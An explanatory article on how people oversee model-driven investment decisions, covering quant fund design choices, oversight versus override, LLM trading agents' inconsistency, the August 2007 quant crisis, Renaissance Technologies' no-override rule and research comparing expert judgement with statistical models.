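# The Role of Human Judgement in Overseeing Model-Driven Investment Decisions

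## What is a model-driven investment decision, and where do people enter it?

In a model-driven investment process, a computer model produces the forecasts and usually the trades. In *Man vs. Machine*, Harvey, Rattray and colleagues distinguish quantitative funds, which choose their investments mainly in this way, from discretionary funds, where people make the day-to-day decisions using their own skill. Many firms fall between the two. For example, a manager who picks stocks by hand may still use a computer to narrow the list of candidates.

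People have used models of this kind to manage money for decades, with supervision ranging from a quick look at the day's orders to cutting positions in a crisis. Since about 2022, researchers and firms have also built trading systems around large language models, the technology behind chatbots. These systems produce written analysis as well as forecasts, faster than anyone can read it.

### One trade, from data to order

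*Challenges in Quantitative Equity Management* (Fabozzi, Focardi and Jonas, 2008) divides a model-driven process into three parts: an input system that supplies data and rules, a forecasting engine that predicts returns and risks, and a portfolio construction engine that turns the predictions into positions.

Suppose a fund has $10 million and a list of 500 American companies. Once a month its model ranks all 500, buys the 50 with the highest forecasts and shorts the 50 with the lowest. Shorting a stock means borrowing it, selling it and buying it back later to return it, which makes money if the price falls. This month the fund buys $200,000 of shares in one of the 500, a furniture maker.

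Long before that order, someone had to decide what the fund was for. This fund buys and shorts equal amounts of stock, so its profit depends mostly on the gap in returns between the stocks it buys and those it shorts, and much less on whether the market rises. A client who wanted to beat a stock index would need a different portfolio built from the same forecasts. Fabozzi and colleagues point out that the long-short design replaces exposure to market falls with exposure to sudden reversals in the gap. The client and the manager must decide whether they prefer that risk.

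The input system comes next. A signal is a measurable quantity that researchers expect to predict returns. The fund's signal is asset growth, which is how much a company's total assets rose over the past year. Companies that expand quickly have tended to earn lower stock returns afterwards, so the furniture maker, which closed two factories and saw its assets fall 8 percent, scores well. People chose the signal and the data vendor. They also decided whether to leave out banks, whose balance sheets differ greatly from a manufacturer's, and how long to wait before using a company's annual accounts. The wait matters because accounts for a year ending in December reach investors months later. A test that uses them in January suffers from look-ahead bias, which means it relies on information that investors did not have at the time.

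The forecasting engine converts asset growth into an expected return. Its simplest form is a linear regression, which fits a straight line through past pairs of asset growth and later return. Suppose each additional 10 percentage points of growth lowers next month's forecast by 0.1 points. A company that grew 20 percent then gets a forecast 0.28 points below the furniture maker's. A real fund would combine several signals, and people decide which ones to include. They usually want to see a backtest first, which simulates how the strategy would have performed on past data. They customarily summarize a backtest with the Sharpe ratio, which is the average annual return above the risk-free rate divided by the annual volatility of returns. A strategy that beats Treasury bills by 6 points a year with 10 percent volatility has a Sharpe ratio of 0.6.

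People also choose the kind of model. BNP Paribas Asset Management's *Quant investing in 2026* says this choice needs human judgement, as does guarding against overfitting, where a model fits chance patterns in past data and then fails in live markets. The firm sells quant funds and so has reason to stress the role of people, though it is hard to see who else would do either job in the example.

In portfolio construction, the furniture maker's forecast ranks 12th of 500, which puts it in the top tenth. "Buy the top tenth, short the bottom tenth" is a rule of thumb. *Power Sorting*, a paper on building such portfolios, observes that researchers usually form ten groups with little motivation beyond getting a decent spread between the extremes. A fund could instead use an optimizer, a program that searches for the mix of positions with the best balance of forecast return and risk. Either way,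 someone sets the risk limits, which cap how much the fund may hold in one stock or industry and how many stocks it may change each month. A hard limit is one that ordinary code enforces and that neither a model nor a persuasive person can get around.

The order is now ready, and a person may or may not look at it before it goes out.

A larger decision is how much capital and leverage to give the model. Leverage means holding positions worth more than the fund's own money. The example fund already has $20 million of positions, long and short, on $10 million of capital. Fabozzi and colleagues describe a case where a broker requires only a 20 percent margin, so each dollar of capital supports five dollars of purchases and five of short sales. With that margin, the fund could hold $50 million each way. If its purchases then fell 1 percent and its shorted stocks rose 1 percent, it would lose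 $1 million, a tenth of its capital, even though the model's forecasts were the same as they would have been without the extra leverage.

Finally, someone has to decide when to retire the model. The usual prompt is a drawdown, the fall in a portfolio's value from its previous peak. A fund that drops from $12 million to $9 million has a drawdown of 25 percent. During a drawdown, it is hard to tell bad luck from a signal that has stopped working. If returns follow a bell curve, a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 will lag the risk-free rate in about three years out of ten even when it is working as designed. But signals do fade. Fabozzi and colleagues cite a test by Khandani and Lo in which the average daily return of a strategy that bets on price moves reversing fell from 1.35 percent in 1995 to 0.13 percent in 2007.

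### The choices inside a model that nobody overrides

One head of quantitative investment told Fabozzi and colleagues that the aim was to express the firm's investment opinions in a model and then never override it. That policy is coherent, but it still relies on human opinion. People apply their opinions when they design the model instead of during the trading day, which makes those opinions harder to see.

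Walter, Weber and Weiss (2022), in *Non-Standard Errors in Portfolio Sorts*, measured how much design choices matter by trying every combination of them. They listed 14 decisions a researcher makes when turning a signal into a long-short portfolio, such as whether to include financial companies, how to treat very cheap shares and whether to give every stock the same weight. These decisions produce 69,120 combinations for a signal from annual accounts. With asset growth, the signal that picked the furniture maker, the average version earned 0.47 percent a month on American stocks between 1968 and 2021, and the standard deviation across versions was 0.20 percentage points. With $10 million on each side, a version one standard deviation below the average makes $27,000 a month before trading costs, while a version of the same investment idea one standard deviation above makes $67,000.

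The direction of the result was much steadier than its size. Across the 40 signals that Walter and colleagues examined, about 98 percent of versions had a positive average return, though roughly a third were not statistically significant by the usual standard. Counting all combinations equally may exaggerate the spread, since a professional would reject many of them. Walter and colleagues partly addressed this for asset growth by fixing the choices that most obviously matter, including the number of groups and the weighting. The remaining ten decisions still produced sizeable differences.

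Sharpe ratios are just as sensitive to such choices. *Non-standard errors in asset pricing* (Soebhag, Van Vliet and Verwijmeren, 2024) found that drawing the boundaries between groups from stocks on all three main American exchanges, rather than the New York Stock Exchange alone, raised the average ratio across strategies from 0.46 to 0.63. An earlier version of the study, summarized in *How You Sort Matters in Sorting Factor Portfolios* (Swedroe, 2022), tried all 256 combinations of eight two-way choices. The Sharpe ratio of a value strategy, which buys stocks that look cheap against measures such as book value, ranged from 0.18 to 1.24.

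A computer generated all those variants, but *Nonstandard Errors* (2024) suggests that real researchers' results scatter too. In that experiment, 164 research teams tested the same hypotheses on the same data, and their estimates differed by sizeable amounts. The teams also underestimated how much they would disagree. So a fund that never intervenes in a trade has still picked one version out of thousands, and it may not know how lucky or unlucky that pick was.

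### Oversight, overlay and override

Once the model is running, people can intervene in ways that are easy to confuse, and the furniture maker can illustrate each.

Oversight means checking that a model's inputs, outputs and risks make sense, without adding a forecast. For example, an analyst with no view on the furniture maker's prospects notices that its recorded assets fell by 90 percent, finds in the company's filing that the data vendor misplaced a decimal point, and has the model rank the stocks again with the right figure. Oversight can also cover the whole portfolio. In Institutional Investor's *Did the Model Do Anything Stupid*, Jonathan White of Rosenberg Equities, a quantitative manager, describes reviews that look for the intended exposures and for unexpected pockets of risk.

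An overlay is a human forecast that the fund routinely adds to the model's output. Every month the fund's analysts predict a return for each of the 500 companies, and the fund averages their figure with the model's. Because the analysts are pessimistic about housing, the furniture maker falls from 12th to 70th, and the fund no longer buys it. Fabozzi and colleagues point out that people's forecasts tend to be on a different scale from the model's, which makes the two hard to average.

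An override is a decision to block, change or reverse the model's output in a particular case. For example, a portfolio manager might read that a furniture maker's auditor has resigned and cancel the model's queued order to buy $200,000 of the company's shares.

In practice oversight overlaps with override, since a check is of little use if nobody may act on it. Terminology also varies. Fabozzi and colleagues reserve "overriding" for a manager who substitutes his or her own forecast for the model's, and they count pulling a suspicious trade as oversight. Two-thirds of the managers in their survey allowed only 5 to 10 percent discretion or oversight, and on that definition some of this share consisted of blocked trades.

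### How an AI analyst differs from an older model

A large language model is a program trained on a large body of text to predict what comes next, and it answers a question by generating text piece by piece. A large language model agent is such a model inside ordinary software that lets it repeatedly look things up, keep notes and take actions without a person typing each request. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, divides a trading agent into perception, memory, reasoning and execution. An AI analyst is a system that uses a large language model to research investments and recommend or make decisions.

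To assess the furniture maker, the software fetches the annual report, recent news, the share price and any notes it stored after the company's last results. The language model writes an assessment and a recommendation. Further code turns the recommendation into an order or sends it to a manager, and later feeds the outcome back in.

An AI analyst differs from the regression most obviously in its input. The regression receives a single number for the furniture maker, minus 8 percent. An AI analyst can process the passage in the annual report explaining that the company closed two factories, and can treat that differently from a fire or a forced sale. But text has its own timing problems. Xia and colleagues warn that a news archive often records when an item was published rather than when a trading system could have received it, and that companies revise some disclosures after first release.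 A backtest on such an archive can therefore contain unintended look-ahead bias.

An AI analyst also writes a rationale, which gives overseers more to examine than a regression's coefficients. But the rationale is also generated text and needs checking like the rest of the output. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) examined the reasoning behind such recommendations and repeatedly found stale information, misread ratios and faulty arithmetic across different models and prompts. Many answers were sound, and the study gives no error rates, on the grounds that they depend too heavily on the prompt and the model. Xia and colleagues also warn that an explanation may not faithfully reflect what the agent went on to execute.

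Language models can also be less repeatable than a fitted regression, which returns the same forecast every time it receives the same data. In *AlphaForgeBench*, Zhang, You and colleagues (2026) gave six language models daily Bitcoin prices and indicators for 2025 and had each one choose every day to buy, hold or sell. They ran each model five times under identical conditions, at the setting that is supposed to remove randomness from its word choice. Any two runs of the Gemini 3 Pro preview agreed on only 36 to 48 percent of actions. One run lost nearly half its money, while others stayed near break-even. Runs of the preview of Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller model, agreed on about 85 percent of actions, but their final results still diverged. The test design magnified the effect of these disagreements, because every purchase committed all the capital and every sale liquidated the whole position.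 In a portfolio of 100 stocks, some of the differences would probably average out.

*LLM Output Drift* (2025), a study of financial workflows, cites work by the company Thinking Machines Lab that traces most of the variation to batching. Servers process many users' requests together, and the size of the batch slightly alters the arithmetic. A tiny numerical difference can change one word of the model's output, and everything after that word may then change. The same work produced software that removes the effect, so this source of inconsistency is an avoidable engineering problem.

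The wording of a request also gives people a new way to influence the decision, often without their noticing. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, collected requests for savings and investment advice from about a thousand Americans and put them to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The model recommended larger holdings of diversified stock funds in response to men's requests than to women's. About two-thirds of the gap came from differences in what the men and women had written, and the rest came from adding a label such as "I am a man" to otherwise identical text. Household advice is very different from a fund's investment research, but such a remark could not affect the regression in the example, which has no variable for it.

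A fund can avoid much of the inconsistency by having the language model write a trading rule as computer code instead of making a fresh decision each day. The same code run on the same data always yields the same trades. Zhang and colleagues also tested this approach and found that turning up the randomness setting changed the models' average Sharpe ratios by less than 0.008. Those are averages over many strategies, so two requests for one strategy may still produce different code. According to AI Street's *Inside Man Group's AlphaGPT*, Man Group's system follows this pattern, proposing, coding and backtesting signals before any person sees the results. The signals that pass go to the firm's usual investment committee as fixed rules, which its members can test, cap and eventually retire like any other signal.

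## How have quantitative funds overseen their models?

In 2007, most quantitative managers told Fabozzi and colleagues that they let the model pick the trades and had a person stop a few of them. The study surveyed 31 asset managers, 15 American and 16 European, and included interviews with 12 managers and 8 consultants and fund-rating agencies. About half of the surveyed firms ranked among the largest managers in their countries.

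The firms varied widely in how much they relied on models. Of the firms, 42 percent used models to run more than nine-tenths of their stock portfolios, while 22 percent used them for less than a twentieth. Some respondents were therefore judging a method that their own firm barely used. The answers are self-reported and nearly twenty years old. They are most useful for their detail, because several managers explained what they checked and why.

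### What the checks look for

Two-thirds of the firms limited human discretion to 5 or 10 percent and used it mainly to catch trades that made no sense. One head of quantitative equity described decisions as 95 percent model-driven. For the rest, someone checked the trader's list and pulled a trade if necessary.

Managers may cancel a trade because of news. A model that uses annual accounts and past prices can't account for a takeover rumour that began that morning, so it may short a stock whose price has just jumped for a good reason. Managers also check large positions more closely, because mistakes there cost more. Some consult a fundamental analyst, who studies individual companies, before every trade, while others do so only for their biggest trades or when they know of something like management turmoil or a production bottleneck. At one firm, software partly automates the news check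 by scanning the news and flagging affected stocks.

A manager at a large quantitative firm gave the example of a model that recommends a German bank. In 2007 an analyst might have known that German banks had invested heavily in American subprime mortgages, a fact missing from the model. The manager said that the firm used no fundamental overrides in its quantitative funds, but that an analyst's view could help with a big move. Skipping the bank because of the analyst's warning would, however, effectively be an override.

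Firms differed in how much discretion they gave their managers. One allowed a little discretion over risk and none over the model, so its managers could presumably shrink the portfolio but not favour one stock over another. At another, portfolio managers talked more to traders during extreme events. Fabozzi and colleagues attributed some of the variation to managers' backgrounds. People who came from academia or from index funds, which track a market, tended to keep discretion low because they had long experience with models. Firms that started out picking stocks using their own judgement tended to allow a great deal of discretion, especially in unusual markets.

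Investors' advisers also disagreed. One consultant's clients had no worries about fully automated funds. Another consultant wanted people to step in before and after the optimizer runs, especially before trading, because the manager needs to know about takeovers and similar events. The managers were evenly split on whether most quantitative processes were moving toward full automation, with 38 percent on each side and the rest giving no opinion.

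### The case for adding a human forecast

Overlays go further than these checks, and most of the managers disliked them. Of the 31 managers, 21 (68%) disagreed that the most effective process combines quantitative tools with a fundamental overlay, eight agreed, and two had no opinion. Most of the consultants and rating agencies sided with the majority. One consultant argued that once you trust a model, human additions bring emotion back in, and that it is better to improve the model itself.

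That advice suits problems that recur. If a model keeps buying companies shortly before they issue new shares, researchers can add share issuance as a signal and test it on decades of data. They cannot do the same for a particular merger or political crisis, because it happens only once.

The minority based its case largely on this kind of information. A supplier of models said that it is difficult to turn everything an analyst knows into model inputs, citing the yen-dollar exchange rate. An exchange rate is already a number, so the hard part is presumably working out what it means for each company. At a firm that used an overlay systematically, people read companies' annual and quarterly filings, including the footnotes, and looked at things like increases in daily sales. The manager there valued this as a commonsense check but doubted that most analysts were good enough to improve returns,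 and noted that they cost far more than a $15,000 computer.

A quantitative fund usually spreads its money over hundreds of small positions, so no single one can make or lose much. Hedge funds compensate by borrowing to hold more of everything. One consultant thought it wiser to have a person decide where to bet more heavily. Leverage worsened quantitative funds' losses in August 2007, which gives the argument some support, although a concentrated bet can also lose heavily.

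None of this shows whether overlays make or lose money. Firms moving toward a mix of models and analysts told Fabozzi and colleagues that they planned to measure who or what added value by splitting each fund's return between its sources.

There is a more disciplined way to use human judgement than averaging two forecasts. A manager can state a belief as a probability and let the data revise it through Bayes' theorem:

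P(H | A) = P(A | H) × P(H) / P(A)

H is a hypothesis, such as "this signal still works", and A is new evidence, such as a losing year. P(H) is the probability the manager gives H before seeing the evidence, called the prior, and P(H | A) is the probability afterwards. A signal with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 has a losing year about 31 percent of the time when it works. If a dead signal has one 50 percent of the time, a manager who starts out 70 percent sure that the signal works should be 59 percent sure after one losing year. A manager who starts out 95 percent sure should still be 92 percent sure.

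Both people have reasoned correctly and still disagree because a single year of returns contains so little information. The theorem keeps each person's beliefs consistent, but as Fabozzi and colleagues observe, it doesn't specify where the starting probability should come from. For rare events, the kind that make managers want to intervene, the answer depends almost entirely on that starting probability.

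### August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, many long-short quantitative funds lost more in three days than was possible according to their risk models. Share prices rose on the first two of those days, so a falling market cannot explain those two days' losses. Press reports put the month's losses at 5 to 30 percent for some of the industry's most consistently profitable funds. David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, described moves of 25 standard deviations several days in a row. If returns followed a bell curve, a move that large would not happen once in the life of the universe, so the sensible conclusion is that the risk estimates were wrong.

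Funds keep their positions secret, which makes the week hard to study. *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) uses a stand-in, the same price-reversal strategy whose returns had fallen so sharply since 1995. Each day the strategy buys the stocks that did worse than average the day before and shorts those that did better, with equal money on each side. A stock that trailed the average by 2 percentage points gets twice the position of one that trailed by 1 point. The paper tests the strategy on actual American share prices, ignoring trading costs.

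They also had to guess how much the funds had borrowed. They measured leverage as long plus short positions divided by capital, which puts the fund that bought the furniture maker at 2 to 1. At that level, the strategy earned an average of 0.57 percent a day in 1998 and 0.15 percent in 2006. To keep earning the 1998 return, a manager would have needed leverage of about 8 to 1 by 2006. This is an inference about what managers had reason to do, and it depends on the starting year. Starting from 1999, when the strategy earned 0.44 percent a day, the figure is about 6 to 1.

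The table gives the simulated returns for the week, with the return on the S&P 500 index of large American companies for comparison.

| Day | S&P 500 | Strategy at 2 to 1 | Strategy at 8 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, August 6 | +2.42% | +0.50% | +2.01% |
| Tuesday, August 7 | +0.62% | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday, August 8 | +1.44% | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday, August 9 | −2.95% | −2.86% | −11.43% |
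| Friday, August 10 | +0.04% | +5.92% | +23.67% |

Khandani and Lo explain this pattern as a chain of forced sales. The trouble began with securities built on American subprime mortgages. A large firm that held both mortgage securities and a quantitative stock portfolio needed cash, perhaps because its lenders demanded more collateral. Mortgage securities were hard to sell, so it sold the stocks it owned and had to buy back the ones it had shorted. This lowered the prices of the stocks it sold and raised the prices of those it bought back, so anyone who held a similar portfolio lost money on both.

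Many quantitative funds were trading on similar signals by the summer of 2007. The average stock-trading hedge fund in the database that Khandani and Lo used had grown from $62 million in January 1994 to $229 million in July 2007. Researchers at different funds were finding the same patterns in the same historical data, and many of them used the same commercial software to control risk. *Simons at Renaissance Cracks Code, Doubling Assets* (Teitelbaum, 2007) reported that Renaissance Technologies and its rival AQR Capital Management shared four of their ten largest stock holdings that June: Johnson & Johnson, Lockheed Martin, IBM and Chevron. These companies are so large that many funds would own them anyway. Better evidence comes from a letter to investors that August, in which Renaissance's founder, James Simons, wrote that other long-short funds undoubtedly shared some of his firm's signals.

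Leverage then turned losses into more selling. For example, a fund with $10 million of capital and $80 million of positions that lost 4.64 percent of its capital on Tuesday would be down $464,000. Because its longs had fallen and its shorts had risen, its positions would still total about $80 million, but its capital would be about $9.5 million, raising its leverage to 8.4 to 1. To get back to 8 to 1, it would have to close about $3.7 million of positions, or eight dollars for every dollar it lost. Those trades would push prices the same way as the trades that caused the loss, forcing other funds with similar positions to cut theirs too. By Thursday, funds that mainly owned stocks were probably also cutting risk, which may explain part of that day's fall in the S&P 500. The selling then ran out, or bargain hunters arrived, and prices rebounded quickly.

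The simulated returns come from real prices, and press reports confirm that funds lost heavily, but the forced seller is a hypothesis. Khandani and Lo had no access to any fund's records and warned that they might be very wrong. They inferred a forced seller from several clues. The market rose on Tuesday and Wednesday, so ordinary stock funds were probably not the ones selling. Losses were worst in several groups of mid-sized companies, where this kind of strategy is most practical. The size of Friday's rebound fits earlier sellers who needed cash and knew nothing bad about the companies. The same strategy also showed no sign of stress in August 1998, when Russia defaulted and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management ran into trouble, so something had changed since then. The obvious candidates are more money in similar strategies and more leverage.

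In a follow-up also called *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2011) simulated portfolios built on five common stock-picking factors and examined records of individual transactions. They found signs that funds had begun unwinding such portfolios in July and continued until the end of the year. A simple market-making strategy, which profits by standing ready to buy from sellers and sell to buyers, also lost money that week in their simulations. They suggest that prices moved so far partly because traders who would normally have absorbed the selling withdrew from August 8. This explanation is also conjecture from simulations, though it rests on finer data than the first study.

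Cutting a model's positions that week could make losses much larger. At 8 to 1 leverage, a fund that held its positions from Monday to Friday lost 1.7 percent, adding up the daily returns. A fund that halved them on Wednesday night lost 7.8 percent, and one that closed them all on Thursday night lost 25 percent. But nobody could know on Thursday night that a rebound would come on Friday, and lenders' limits forced some managers to cut their positions. One manager in the 2007 survey said that an overlay in those weeks would have been disastrous because the market was moving too fast. Others thought that human judgement was especially useful in extreme situations. Participants also admitted that the amount of leverage in the market had surprised them. A fund's own trading model would probably not have revealed it, and by the time prices did, it was too late to choose a safer level of leverage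 calmly.

### Renaissance's rule and its exceptions

Renaissance Technologies faced the same choice that week, with its founder, Jim Simons, present. Simons, a mathematician and former codebreaker, started the firm in 1982. Its best-known fund, Medallion, trades almost entirely for employees. Bloomberg's *How Renaissance’s Medallion Fund Became Finance’s Blackest Box* (2016) reported that the fund had returned almost 80 percent a year before fees.

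Simons told the New Yorker that the key to his success was that he "never overrode the model" (quoted in Crossing Wall Street's *The New Yorker Profiles Jim Simons*, 2017). He had explained why in earlier comments, transcribed by Alpha Architect (2013). At some firms, a trader follows a model's advice only when he likes it. Simons objected that nobody can test such a process, because nobody can reconstruct how the trader would have felt about the advice on a particular morning thirteen years ago. A backtest of the model therefore describes a strategy that the firm does not really follow. This is a good argument against frequent intervention, but a weaker one against intervening once a decade, which would leave most of the backtest intact.

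The rule also leaves people free to change the model. In *James H. Simons, PhD* (2023), an interview with the Journal of Investment Consulting, Simons said that Renaissance had a single system and revised it constantly, sometimes making a change and later reversing it. Some parts had been wrong from the beginning because the researchers had mistaken noise for a signal. So when people at Renaissance disagree with the model, they rewrite it. They can test the rewrite on past data, which they could not do with a decision based on a trader's mood.

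Peter Brown joined Renaissance in 1993 and became co-chief executive when Simons retired at the end of 2009. In Goldman Sachs' *A conversation with Renaissance Technologies CEO Peter Brown* (2023), he listed "no interference" among the firm's principles, explaining that its scientists know how to build mathematical models but have no special insight into markets. He added that the firm does cut back on rare occasions, when it thinks the model underestimates the risk of something happening in the world.

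Brown's first example was a warning he ignored. In early 2000, Medallion was doing very well and Renaissance held large positions in internet stocks. The head of risk control told Brown the positions worried him. Brown replied that the computer knew what it was doing. The dot-com bubble burst in March, and the firm took large losses on three consecutive days. Brown worked through two nights trying to understand them. The firm recovered, and Brown offered to resign for failing to appreciate the risk. Simons refused, saying the experience had made Brown more valuable.

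The risk manager had pointed out that the positions were very large, without making any forecast about internet stocks. This was a clear case of oversight, but Brown dismissed it as if it were interference.

The roles changed in August 2007, when Brown came back from holiday to find Simons frightened and wanting to cut positions heavily. Paul Broder, the risk chief, also wanted to cut, and Robert Mercer, who ran the trading side of the business with Brown, did not object. The model was producing larger predictions than Brown had ever seen. He concluded that other funds were selling off similar holdings and driving prices to absurd levels, and that Renaissance should hold its positions or even add to them. The others outvoted him three to one, but he persuaded them to cut more slowly, and prices then rebounded strongly.

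Brown was also using judgement, not just defending the model. He explained the losses with a theory about what other funds were doing, and increasing positions beyond the level the model set would also have overridden it. Simons later told Brown that Brown had been so aggressive only because he knew Simons was determined to reduce risk. If that is right, they disagreed less than the vote suggested.

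Published accounts disagree about whether Renaissance sold. Bloomberg reported that Medallion lost almost $1 billion, around a fifth of the fund, in a matter of days, and that the executives were on the verge of giving in when the market turned. Bloomberg concluded that people should leave the models alone. In Gregory Zuckerman's 2019 biography of Simons, as summarised by Jewish Insider's *In new book, Greg Zuckerman tells the story of hedge fund manager* (2019), Simons decided to sell. Some people later complained that the gains would have been larger if he had not overridden the system, but he answered that he would make the same decision again. A review of the book from the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, describes "panicked sales" on at least one occasion.

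The evidence that Renaissance sold looks stronger. Bloomberg relied on more than two dozen interviews with people who had known, worked with or competed against the executives, who declined to comment. Brown took part in the decision and spoke on the record. He was recalling events from sixteen years earlier, and the story flatters him, since the market proved him right. But he didn't need to invent the sales to look good, and the biography also reports them.

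Simons may have meant only that he never replaced the model's forecasts with his own. Cutting every position by a third doesn't change the model's ranking of stocks, but the model also determines how much to hold, so anyone who reduces that amount changes its output. The people who complained about lost gains evidently saw it that way.

It is unclear whether the sales were a mistake. Medallion finished August up 3.9 percent, according to Teitelbaum, and Bloomberg reported a gain of 85.9 percent for 2007, so the cut did no lasting harm. The people who complained already knew about the rebound. Zuckerman writes that Simons did not know whether his firm could survive much greater losses.

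A hypothetical example shows how much this consideration can matter. Suppose that selling everything locks in the losses so far, while holding on gains 20 percent if prices rebound and destroys the fund if they do not. Holding on then has the better average outcome only if the chance of ruin is below one in six, so a manager could be 80 percent confident of a rebound and still be right to sell. Now suppose that the fund has enough spare cash to survive further falls, so that the bad outcome is a 30 percent loss. Holding on is then better on average if the chance of that loss is below 40 percent. Brown drew a similar lesson from 2007, which was to keep enough in reserve to hang on. A fund that wants to follow its model through a crisis has to limit its borrowing beforehand so that it can survive the losses.

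Renaissance did have more in reserve in the autumn of 2008, but the danger by then was that a firm holding its collateral might fail. Two senior executives from one such firm visited to say that the money was safe. Brown was inclined to believe them. Simons thought that they would never have asked for the meeting unless their firm was in serious trouble, and Renaissance withdrew its money. The other firm disappeared shortly afterwards. A model that forecasts prices has no input for the executives' motives, and Renaissance could act on Simons's judgement of them without changing the model's trades.

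Renaissance briefly stopped trading during the flash crash of May 6, 2010. The Dow Jones index of American shares fell by 9 or 10 percent, in Brown's recollection, and recovered about half an hour later. Renaissance's staff saw other people's trades going through at absurd prices and noticed long delays in the price data reaching the firm. A model working from late prices will produce bad trades however good its forecasts are. The staff could check this fault directly and tell when it was safe to resume, whereas the argument in 2007 had been about whether prices would come back, which nobody in the room could know.

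## Do people improve results when they overrule a model?

An override can be wrong more often than right and still pay, as long as it saves enough when it is right. Suppose that it gains G when right and costs L when wrong, compared with leaving the model alone. If p is the chance that it is right, it pays on average when p × G is greater than (1 − p) × L, which rearranges to:

p > L / (G + L)

Say a fund has lost money for three days and its manager is thinking about cutting its positions. Cutting would save $15 million if the fall continues and forgo $10 million if prices rebound. The manager should cut if the chance of a further fall is above 10/25, or 40 percent. If selling the positions and buying them back costs $1 million either way, the threshold rises to 11/25, or 44 percent.

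Leverage can lower the threshold a lot, so selling could have made sense for Renaissance in August 2007 even if a rebound looked likely. Suppose the fund has borrowed so much that a further fall would lead its lender to sell the remaining positions at poor prices, costing the fund another $25 million. Cutting positions now would save $40 million if prices fell further, and the threshold drops to 10/50, or 20 percent. A manager who puts the chance of a further fall at 30 percent should therefore cut, but would be right to hold if the fund had no loan.

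In the formula, p is how often such calls turn out to be right, which may differ from how sure the manager feels. In the first example, a manager who feels 60 percent sure but is right 35 percent of the time loses an average of $1.25 million per cut.

### Experts against statistical models

Psychologists have compared expert judgement with statistical formulas since the 1950s, and the formulas usually do at least as well. Paul Meehl reviewed 20 such studies in 1954, on subjects like academic performance and parole violations, and found that the formulas outperformed the people (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015, *Algorithm Aversion*). *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) later pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average. Formulas were clearly more accurate in 33 to 47 percent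 of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts in only 6 percent, by Alpha Architect's (2014) count. The two were roughly equal in about half the studies, but a formula is usually much cheaper than an expert.

Most of this research compares a formula with an unaided expert, but a portfolio manager sees the model's answer before deciding whether to reject it. Alpha Architect, which argues for model-driven investing, describes a 1984 study by Leli and Filskov that tested something closer to the manager's situation. Psychologists used test results to judge whether patients had suffered intellectual deterioration from brain damage. The formula was right 83 percent of the time and experienced clinicians 58 percent. When the clinicians could see the formula's answers, they improved to 75 percent, which was still less accurate than the formula alone.

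A trading signal can fade as more funds use it, unlike the signs of a brain injury, which don't change when more clinicians learn to detect them. Models of markets are therefore less dependable than the formulas in these studies, which leaves more for people to correct. But markets are also harder for people to forecast, and people often get little feedback on whether their last correction was a good one.

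### The broken leg

Meehl himself described a case in which a person should overrule the formula. A formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday because he nearly always does, but he broke his leg that morning. Someone who knows this should ignore the formula. The injury is decisive, it can be checked, and the formula has no input for it. The danger is that people treat too many cases as exceptions of this kind.

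Markets complicate this because prices react to news too. Suppose the furniture maker's auditor resigns and its shares fall 20 percent within minutes. A manager who then cancels the model's buy order avoids a purchase based on accounts that may be false. The cancellation does not spare the fund the 20 percent fall, because the fund did not yet own the shares. The decision is sensible even if the manager has no view on whether the shares will now rise or fall.

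Company sales forecasts provide a large test of whether people can tell when they have a good reason to overrule a model. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) covers more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. Software forecast each product's sales, and staff could then adjust the figure for things like a planned promotion. On average, the changes improved accuracy at three of the four companies. Large changes tended to help more than small ones, which often reduced accuracy. Upward changes were much less likely to help than downward ones.

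An earlier version of the study, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), gives the details. Three of the four companies were manufacturers that made monthly forecasts and changed most of them. The fourth was a retailer that made weekly forecasts and changed about a tenth of them. In the table, the error is the average gap between forecast and actual sales, as a percentage of actual sales. A small change is one that is smaller than the median change in the same direction.

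| Change | Error before | Error after | Small changes in the right direction | Large changes in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 29.1% | 39.6% | 55% | 74% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 46.9% | 26.6% | 63% | 79% |
| Retailer, upward | 32.1% | 64.9% | 36% | 61% |
| Retailer, downward | 40.9% | 28.5% | 77% | 82% |

The manufacturers' upward changes show why being right most of the time may not be enough. About 66 percent went in the right direction, but nearly half of those overshot, so the right-direction changes reduced the error by only about 4 percentage points on average. Changes in the wrong direction raised it by 44 points. With those gains and losses, the staff would have needed to pick the right direction about nine times in ten to break even.

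The measure of error makes upward changes look somewhat worse than they were. If 100 units sell, a forecast of 200 counts as a 100 percent error and a forecast of 50 as only a 50 percent error. By the median, which extreme cases barely affect, the manufacturers' upward changes reduced the error slightly, from 20.2 to 17.6 percent, though a minority of them made the forecasts much worse. The retailer's upward changes did badly on both measures.

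Fildes and colleagues suggest that large changes did better because staff make them only when they have reliable information. That fits the broken-leg argument, but they inferred the quality of the information from the size of the change instead of recording the reason for each one. The staff also had two advantages over most fund managers. First, they knew about their own company's promotions before anyone else did, whereas a manager who trades on similar private information about a listed company may be breaking the law. Second, some of the software was easy to improve on. At the retailer, repeating the previous week's sales was more accurate on average than the software's forecast.

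### Losing faith in a model that makes mistakes

People are quick to give up on a model after watching it err, even when the alternative is worse. Dietvorst and colleagues ran five experiments with about 2,400 participants. In three, people used applications to predict how well business-school students had done. In the other two, they ranked American states by number of airline passengers. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, usually their own.

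The model's forecasts were more accurate than people's in every experiment. People's errors were 15 to 29 percent larger in the student task and nearly twice as large in the airline task. But participants who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. Of the 741 people who saw both sets of results before choosing, 610 saw the model do better, and this group was still among the least likely to choose it. Watching a person make larger mistakes did not consistently reduce confidence in the person.

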